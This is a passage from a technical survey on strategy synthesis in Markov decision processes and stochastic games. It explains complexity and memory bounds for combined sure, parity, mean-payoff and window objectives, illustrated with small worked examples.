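If the required point is an end of the segment, the algorithm needs another round. For (2/3, 2/3), it can give the bike weight 2 and the board weight 1, which leaves only the green die of pair 2. That die ends the game at once, so the point is achievable. For (1/3, 1), only the red die remains, so that point is not achievable. Each round lowers the dimension of the face, so there are at most n rounds.

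In the third variant of the problem, the objectives have a priority order, and an optimum may not exist. If the contestant cares most about the bike, he can win it with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but not equal to 1. If he cares most about the board, he can guarantee it, but only by choosing pair 1 and rolling the green die, which never wins the bike. This priority order is severe, because it rules out rolling the red die of pair 2 up to ten times and then the green one, which would win the board with probability 0.9997 and the bike with probability 0.3337. He would give up 0.0003 on the first objective to gain 0.3337 on the second. Without a sure condition, the achievable set is closed, and a tiny sacrifice in the first objective can bring only a small gain in the second.

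The algorithm finds an optimum, or shows that there is none, by deleting suboptimal actions for one target after another, as it would without a sure condition. After each target, it also deletes the states where the sure condition fails. The table gives the results for all three variants.

| Requirement on the n targets | Complexity | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Strict thresholds | NP ∩ coNP; polynomial time after the first deletion | At most exponential |
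| Non-strict thresholds | EXPTIME | At most exponential |
| Priority order | NP ∩ coNP | Polynomial, if an optimum exists |

EXPTIME is the class of problems that can be solved in at most exponential time. The algorithm for non-strict thresholds takes exponential time because it computes whole Pareto fronts. The strategy for a priority order needs less memory because it does not have to count. A long count helps only when a small loss at the end is acceptable, and an optimal strategy does not allow such a loss.

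All these results assume absorbing targets. Berthon and colleagues leave open the case of other targets and that of several parity thresholds.

*Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives* (November 2026) translates models with clocks into finite MDPs and applies the algorithms above. It gives no new algorithm for ordinary MDPs. The finite MDP can be exponentially larger than the original model, so the complexity bound rises from NP ∩ coNP to its exponential-time counterpart, NEXPTIME ∩ coNEXPTIME.

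The paper also gives a practical example of the caller's problem, in which each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 and must take some time, but all attempts together may take at most one unit of time. A controller that never gives up would have to fit infinitely many attempts into that unit. Timed models exclude such behaviour by requiring time to pass without limit. The controller can succeed with probability 1 if this requirement only has to hold almost surely, but no strategy can if it has to hold surely.

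### Whether the best value is attainable

Yamauchi and Tei distinguish three questions about a sure condition and a second objective. They consider two-player stochastic games in which the controller must use a deterministic finite-memory strategy, while the opponent may use any strategy. Both objectives are Streett conditions, the lists of if-then requirements discussed earlier with priority orders.

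| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can the controller guarantee a given probability q? | coNP-complete |
| Can the controller attain the best value, which nobody has supplied? | P^NP-complete |
| What exactly is the best value? | FP^NP-complete |

FP^NP is the version of P^NP for problems whose answer is a number rather than "yes" or "no". To answer the second question, an algorithm can first find the best value by repeatedly checking whether the controller can guarantee a given q. This search ends because the best value is a fraction whose denominator has only polynomially many digits. The algorithm then checks whether the controller can guarantee the best value itself.

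The value alone does not determine whether a strategy attains it. Suppose the caller's opponent is an operator who answers every call and either connects her at once or puts her in a queue from which she gets through half the time. If he always uses the queue, her best value is 1, but she cannot attain it. If he always connects her at once, the value is still 1, and she attains it with one call. A proof that the value cannot be attained therefore has to use an opponent strategy against which the controller cannot attain it. Yamauchi and Tei prove that some MD strategy of the opponent preserves both the value and whether the controller can attain it, from every state where the controller can secure the sure condition.

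The analysis is simpler in an MDP because there is no opponent. Let R be the set of states from which some deterministic finite-memory strategy satisfies the sure condition surely and the second objective almost surely. The best value for deterministic finite-memory strategies is the highest probability of reaching R without entering a state from which the sure condition cannot be guaranteed. To come within ε of this value, the controller tries to reach R for a bounded number of steps. If it succeeds, it switches to a strategy that satisfies the sure condition surely and the second objective almost surely. Otherwise, it switches to one that guarantees the sure condition. For a fixed MDP, the number of memory modes grows only with log(1/ε). In the caller example, R contains only the state "connected", which she can reach with probability as close to 1 as she likes. In the archive example,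 R is empty, so the value is 0.

There is also a test for whether a finite-memory strategy attains the value. We keep only the actions that do not lower the best value. The controller can attain this value exactly when the remaining actions let it satisfy the sure condition on every run and, almost surely, either satisfy the second objective or end up in states of value 0. The caller fails the test because giving up lowers the value from 1 to 0, which leaves ringing as her only action. If the rule allows her to ring for ever with infinitely many breaks, she passes because taking a break keeps the value at 1.

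The upper bounds on complexity also hold for MDPs, as does the hardness of the question about a given q. A sure condition must hold for every random outcome, so chance acts as an adversary, and even deciding whether the controller of an MDP can surely satisfy a Streett condition is coNP-hard. The hardness proof for the exact value does not carry over, because it doesn't rely on a sure condition, and without one the value of a Streett condition in an MDP can be computed in polynomial time. The proof that attainment is P^NP-hard does not carry over either, because it relies on the opponent's choices.

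Yamauchi and Tei's other main result concerns memory. It allows any Muller objective as the sure condition and any reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on which states the run visits infinitely often. They prove that one deterministic strategy attains the best value from every state where a finite-memory strategy can, with at most

2^(O(n log(n + 1))) · Q · (1 + log R)

memory modes. Here n is the number of states from which the controller can secure the sure condition. Q is the product of the denominators of the random moves from those states, and R is now a common denominator of the rewards.

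For a fixed number of states, the dependence on Q and R cannot be improved in games. Suppose the opponent first chooses between giving the caller a payoff of 0.9 and letting her ring, which gives her 1 if she gets through. She can guarantee at most 0.9, and to do so she must be ready to ring four times. With Q = 2 and R = 10, she therefore needs five modes, as she did for the threshold of 0.9.

In an MDP nobody can offer her that choice, and Yamauchi and Tei claim no matching lower bound. In fact their lemmas imply that the dependence on Q and R disappears. A strategy that passes the test for attainment is already optimal in an MDP, and the test depends only on what happens surely or almost surely. From a given start state, at most

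n · n! · (2n + 1)^(n+1)

modes are therefore enough to attain an attainable optimum, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. In their model, n also counts the random moves as states. The long counters in this section are necessary only for approaching a value or meeting a threshold below it.

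## Average reward combined with parity or worst-case guarantees

An MD strategy can maximise either the long-run average reward or the probability of a parity objective, but often no single MD strategy can do both. The controller then has to divide its time between the two aims. The memory it needs depends mainly on whether it may randomise and whether the bound on the average is strict.

### A counter or a small probability

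Suppose a printing press earns a reward of 1 for each step it prints. The operator must clean it infinitely often and wants a long-run average reward above 0. Each cleaning takes two steps and costs K in total. Neither memoryless deterministic strategy works, because one never cleans the press and the other never earns anything.

Nothing in this MDP is random, so a deterministic strategy produces a single run. The run's average reward is positive only if the operator sometimes prints more than K times between two cleanings. If a memory mode occurred twice during such a stretch, he would keep printing forever. He therefore needs at least K + 2 modes, one for each of K + 1 printing steps and one for the decision to clean. For K = 10, he can use 12 modes to print eleven times and then clean, which earns 11 − 10 = 1 every 13 steps. The memory needed is exponential in the number of binary digits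 of K. For example, K = 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits but requires more than a million modes.

An MR strategy cleans with some probability q at every decision. The expected reward per decision is

(1 − q) · 1 − q · K = 1 − (K + 1) · q,

which is positive exactly when q < 1/(K + 1). For K = 10, the operator can choose any positive q below 1/11. With q = 1/12 he prints eleven times on average between cleanings and earns 1/13 per step, as with the counter. With q = 1/20 he earns 9 every 21 steps on average, or about 0.43 per step. The large number K now appears only in the digits of a probability. In return, he cleans infinitely often only almost surely. If he had to do so on every possible run, he would need the counter even if he could randomise.

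Dantam and Mayr proved in June 2026 that memoryless randomized (MR) strategies are optimal in every finite MDP for the combined objective of strictly positive average reward and parity. Gimbert, Oualhadj and Paul showed in 2011 that deterministic strategies need exponential memory in the worst case.

The proof resembles the one for Muller objectives, but an end component now counts as winning if its largest parity number is even and the controller can stay inside it and almost surely get a positive average reward. In such a component, the controller mostly follows a strategy with a positive average but gives every other action of the component a small positive probability. The average stays positive if these probabilities are small enough, and the run almost surely visits the states with the largest number infinitely often.

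### An average of at least zero

Now suppose that printing has reward 0, cleaning has reward −1, and the average reward only has to be at least 0. The operator can clean at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. His total reward after n steps is then at least −log₂ n, and (log₂ n)/n tends to 0, so his long-run average reward is exactly 0.

No finite-memory strategy can do this, even with randomisation. As with the courier's attempts at the drawbridge, cleaning infinitely often would almost surely take up a positive fraction of the steps and bring the average below 0, so such a strategy meets the combined objective with probability 0. If the average only had to exceed −0.01, cleaning with probability 0.005 at every decision would be enough. A strict bound leaves room for occasional cleanings, but the non-strict bound here leaves none because the best possible average is 0.

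### MR strategies do not carry over to games

If both players have optimal MD strategies in all MDPs, they also have them in all two-player games. This does not hold for MR strategies, and the objective that combines positive average reward with parity is a counterexample.

Suppose that in each round the opponent names 2 or 4, and the first player replies with 1 or 3. His reward is his number minus hers, plus 2. To win, he needs a positive average reward, and the largest number named infinitely often must be even. He wins by always replying with the number just below hers, which gives him a reward of 1 per round.

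To do this he has to remember her last number, and choosing his replies at random cannot replace that memory. If he replies 3 with any positive probability, an opponent who always says 2 beats him, because 3 almost surely occurs infinitely often. If he never replies 3, an opponent who always says 4 makes him lose 1 per round. In the general version, the opponent has n even numbers to choose from, and the first player needs n memory modes. With fewer, he cannot guarantee any positive probability of winning.

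Dantam and Mayr prove that a randomised strategy never needs more memory modes than there are different even parity numbers. Their strategy alternates between two kinds of phase. One kind earns a positive average reward and ends with a small probability at every step. This lets the strategy time these phases roughly without counting steps, and makes them long enough on average to make up for losses when a phase of the other kind is cut short. Dantam and Mayr leave open whether the memory updates have to be random.

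In a game, a player may need exponential memory to keep several average rewards positive. Suppose that in each round the opponent sets k switches and then the player sets k switches. Each setting adds 1 to one reward and subtracts 1 from another, and the player can cancel the effect of the opponent's settings by copying them. Each round also adds a tiny bonus to all 2k rewards. If the opponent's switches were set by fair coin tosses, the player could set his the same way, because the effects would average to zero and leave the bonus. When the opponent chooses her settings, he must remember all of them, which takes 2ᵏ memory modes even if he randomises. For objectives of this kind, a construction by Gimbert and Kelmendi turns MR strategies for MDPs into finite-memory strategies for games. The construction increases memory exponentially, and the example shows that this increase is sometimes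 unavoidable.

In the game with two states mentioned earlier, even finite memory is not enough. We can read it as a story about two players who share an account. The opponent withdraws 1 on each day that she controls it, and the first player deposits 1 on each day that he does. Whoever has control can keep it or hand it over. He wins in either of two cases:

- from some day on, she keeps control for good;
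- she has control infinitely often, and the balance does not tend to minus infinity.

He can win surely by counting her withdrawals, making the same number of deposits, and then handing the account back. But she can withdraw for as long as she likes, so his counter has no upper limit.

With finite memory, he either risks keeping the account forever, which loses, or returns it after at most some number T of days on average. If his opponent hands it over with probability 1/(2T) each day, she withdraws for 2T days on average, and the balance almost surely tends to minus infinity. In an MDP, chance would decide when she hands over the account. If this happened with probability q each day, he could return it with probability q/2 each day and deposit twice as much as she withdraws on average. Dantam and Mayr prove that both players have optimal MR strategies for this objective in all MDPs.

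### Several averages in one MDP

A requirement on a long-run average can concern its expected value or the probability that a run's average reaches a given value. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, give the example of a file server that sends data at 2,000 kB per second to 20% of users and at 20 kB per second to the rest. The administrator is interested in the expected speed, which is 416 kB per second. A user cares more about the probability of getting at least 1,500 kB per second, which is only 0.2.

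An MD strategy is optimal for either kind of requirement when there is one reward, but with several rewards the two kinds need different strategies. Suppose a ranger looks after an eastern and a western forest. Each step spent in a forest adds 1 to that forest's reward, and moving between the forests takes one step and earns nothing.

If both expected averages must be at least 1/2, she can toss a fair coin at the start and stay in the chosen forest forever, which takes two memory modes. An MR strategy that moves with probability q > 0 at every step earns (1 − q)/2 on each reward, which approaches 1/2 as q shrinks but never reaches it. If the road were one-way, an MR strategy could not even come close, for the same reason as in the example with P₁ and P₂. Brázdil and colleagues used a similar example to correct an earlier paper's claim that MR strategies can approximate every achievable vector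 of expected averages.

Now suppose that both averages must be at least 1/2 in the same run. The coin doesn't help, because it leaves each run with an average of 0 in one forest. The ranger has to keep moving between the forests, but the fraction of her steps spent on the road must tend to 0. No finite-memory strategy can do both. With infinite memory, she can succeed by staying for 1 step in each forest, then 2 in each, then 3, and so on. After n rounds she has spent n(n + 1) steps in the forests and about 2n on the road, so both averages tend to 1/2.

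Brázdil and colleagues prove that these two examples are typical. For expected averages, two memory modes with a random switch between them are always enough. In the first mode the controller travels, and in the second it stays in an end component and takes its actions with fixed frequencies. A linear program finds such a strategy in polynomial time. For the steps before the switch, it uses the same flow equations as the program for absorbing targets, except that the controller can also leave a state s by switching there, with probability z(s). For the steps after the switch, it uses the long-run frequency x(s, a) of taking a in s, and the flow into every state s must equal the flow out:

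Σᵤ Σ_b δ(u, b)(s) · x(u, b) = Σₐ x(s, a).

The probabilities z(s) over states in end components add up to 1. In each maximal end component, the sum of z(s) must equal the sum of the frequencies x(s, a). For each reward rᵢ, Σ x(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) must reach the required value.

Under a joint requirement, all the averages must reach given values in the same run with probability at least p. Meeting this requirement exactly may need infinite memory, but for every ε > 0, some MR strategy reaches values at most ε lower with probability at least p. Within each maximal end component, the controller can reach the required averages either almost surely or not at all, so it does not need to remember a decision to stay. It can always stay in the components where it can reach them and head for one of these from everywhere else.

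### Expected averages together with probabilities

*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) combines requirements on the expected average reward with requirements on the probability that the average reaches a threshold. Under this combination, even a single reward can require both memory and randomisation. For example, an investor holds a fund that earns 2 a year and can at any time switch permanently to a start-up that turns out, with equal probability, to earn 10 a year or nothing. He wants an expected average of at least 3, and an average of at least 1 with probability at least 0.55. These thresholds come from an example in the paper.

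If he keeps the fund for ever with probability p, then

expected average = 2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p,

P(average at least 1) = p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2.

The first requirement gives p ≤ 2/3 and the second gives p ≥ 0.1. The controller therefore has to toss a coin and remember the result. An MR strategy that switches with any positive probability each year almost surely switches eventually, so p = 0. If the average only had to be at least 1 with probability 1, an MD strategy would be optimal, because the controller could rule out every end component whose best average is too low.

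With several rewards, the controller may have to treat the same end component differently in different runs. In another example from the paper, one region gives averages of (4, 0), and a second region has two loops like the ranger's forests, with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). The expected averages must be at least 1.1 and 0.5. Each average must also be at least 0.5 with probability at least 0.8, but the two averages don't have to reach 0.5 in the same runs. The solution uses three kinds of run.

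| Share of runs | Behaviour | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Stay in the first region | (4, 0) |
| 0.6 | Alternate between the two loops, with longer and longer stays | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.2 | Stay in the second loop | (0, 1) |

Each average is at least 0.5 in 80% of runs, and the expected averages are 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 4 = 1.1 and 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.5. To find such solutions, Chatterjee and colleagues split each frequency x(s, a) according to which thresholds the run is meant to meet. With n rewards there are 2ⁿ possible sets of thresholds, so the linear program is exponential in n but polynomial in the size of the MDP. For a joint threshold, the linear program only has to distinguish runs that meet all the thresholds from the others, so the running time is also polynomial in n.

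The next table gives an amount of memory that is always enough. The controller can randomise both its actions and its memory updates, except where the table says MD.

| Requirement | To meet it exactly | To come within ε |
|---|---|---|
| One average: expectation or probability | MD | MD |
| One average: both | 2 modes | 2 modes |
| Several averages: expectations | 2 modes | 2 modes |
| Several averages: joint probability | Infinite memory | MR |
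| Several averages: expectations and joint probability | Infinite memory | 3 modes |
| n averages: expectations and separate probabilities | Infinite memory | 2ⁿ + 1 modes |

### A guarantee on every run and a good expectation

A probability threshold still permits some bad runs. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) studies beyond worst-case synthesis, in which the average reward must exceed one bound on every possible run and its expected value must exceed a second, higher bound.

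Suppose a contractor repeatedly chooses between a safe job, which pays 1, and a risky one, which pays 5 or −1 with equal probability. The average must be above 0 on every run. Always taking safe jobs and always taking risky jobs are both MD strategies. The first gives an expected average of 1. The second gives 2 but violates the guarantee, because every job could pay −1. If the guarantee only had to hold almost surely, the contractor could always take risky jobs, since the runs that violate it have probability 0.

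To satisfy the guarantee on every run, the contractor can take K risky jobs and add up the results. If the total is positive, he starts again. Otherwise he takes L safe jobs first, with L large enough to make the total positive. For K = 2, he needs L = 3 safe jobs after two losses, which happen with probability 1/4. The expected average is therefore

(2 · 2 + 1/4 · 3)/(2 + 1/4 · 3) ≈ 1.73.

For K = 10 and L = 11, the total is not positive with probability 11/1,024, and the expected average is about 1.988. As K increases, L grows in proportion, but the probability of needing the safe jobs falls exponentially, so the expected average approaches 2, although no finite-memory strategy attains it.

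This strategy works in end components where the controller can secure the guarantee without leaving. A finite-memory strategy must almost surely leave all other end components. The algorithm of Bruyère and colleagues first shifts the rewards so that the required average is 0, then removes the states from which the controller cannot secure the guarantee. Finally, it sets all rewards to 0 outside the end components where the strategy works. The highest expected average in this modified MDP is the supremum over finite-memory strategies. Their model also allows an adversary to make moves that have probability zero under the random model. If one of these moves occurs, the controller switches to a strategy that secures the guarantee. This switch does not affect the expectation.

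The problem is in NP ∩ coNP and at least as hard as two-player games with average rewards, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The number of memory modes the controller needs is polynomial in the size of the model and in the values of the rewards and bounds, so in the worst case it is exponential in the number of digits in those values.

With infinite memory, the controller can also benefit from end components that a finite-memory strategy has to leave. Suppose safe jobs are available only after the contractor gives up risky ones for good. With finite memory, he must give them up after some fixed number of losses in a row, which almost surely happens, so his expected average is 1. With infinite memory, he can take risky jobs in longer and longer rounds and give up only after a round with an average below 1/2. If the first round is long enough, he is unlikely ever to give up,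 and his expected average is close to 2. The archive example in the previous section uses the same kind of rounds.

Gaba (2026) reports in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* that later work solved the problem for infinite memory. That work also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the version where the guarantee only has to hold almost surely.

Bruyère and colleagues treat travel times in the same way. In their example, a commuter must always arrive within 60 minutes. The car takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than 60, while the bicycle takes 45. The commuter can also try the train and fetch the bicycle if the train is delayed three times in a row, which takes at most 58 minutes and about 37.45 on average. For travel times, infinite memory doesn't help further, but deciding whether a suitable strategy exists is NP-hard.

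### Averages within a window

A run can have a good long-run average and still contain arbitrarily long bad periods. If the contractor takes only risky jobs, his average is almost surely 2, but for every N he almost surely has N losses in a row infinitely often. A window objective with window length ℓ and bound β excludes this by requiring that, from some point on, every step begins a stretch of at most ℓ steps whose average is at least β. In the bounded version, ℓ can be any number but must stay the same throughout the run. With β = 0, the contractor who takes only risky jobs meets either version with probability 0.

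*Life Is Random, Time Is Not* (Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues, 2019) studies such objectives with a probability threshold. Deterministic strategies always suffice. If the condition must hold from the first step, the controller can store the length and total reward of the current window. The requirement that no window stays below β for too long is then a safety objective on a larger MDP, where an MD strategy is optimal. If the condition only has to hold from some point on, polynomial memory is enough for a fixed ℓ, and an MD strategy is enough for the bounded version. The proof treats chance as an adversary inside each end component, because any bad window that an adversary could force will almost surely occur infinitely often by chance.

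Gaba combines two window objectives. Every run must satisfy the objective for a bound α, and the objective for a higher bound β must hold either with probability 1 or with probability at least 1 − ε for any chosen ε > 0. The two probability conditions are equivalent for a single window objective in an MDP, but they differ when every run must also satisfy the objective for α. Suppose the caller from the previous section earns 0 per step while she rings, 2 once she is connected and 1 once she has given up. With α = 1 and β = 2, she must give up after some number N of busy signals, so she reaches the higher bound with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. A larger N brings this as close to 1 as required, but it never equals 1.

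In the table, n is the number of states, p is the smallest positive transition probability, and w is the largest absolute reward. The memory bounds are upper bounds, up to a constant factor.

| Window | Probability of the higher bound | Complexity | Memory modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length ℓ | 1 | Polynomial in n and ℓ | n · ℓ |
| Fixed length ℓ | 1 − ε | Polynomial in n and ℓ | n · log(1/ε)/pⁿ + ℓ |
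| Bounded | 1 | NP ∩ coNP | n³ · w |
| Bounded | 1 − ε | NP ∩ coNP | n · log(1/ε)/pⁿ |

Deterministic strategies with finite memory suffice in all four cases. With ordinary averages, a controller can alternate forever, in longer and longer phases, between securing the guarantee and pursuing the higher value. This is impossible with a window objective, because the controller has only a bounded number of steps to make up for a loss.
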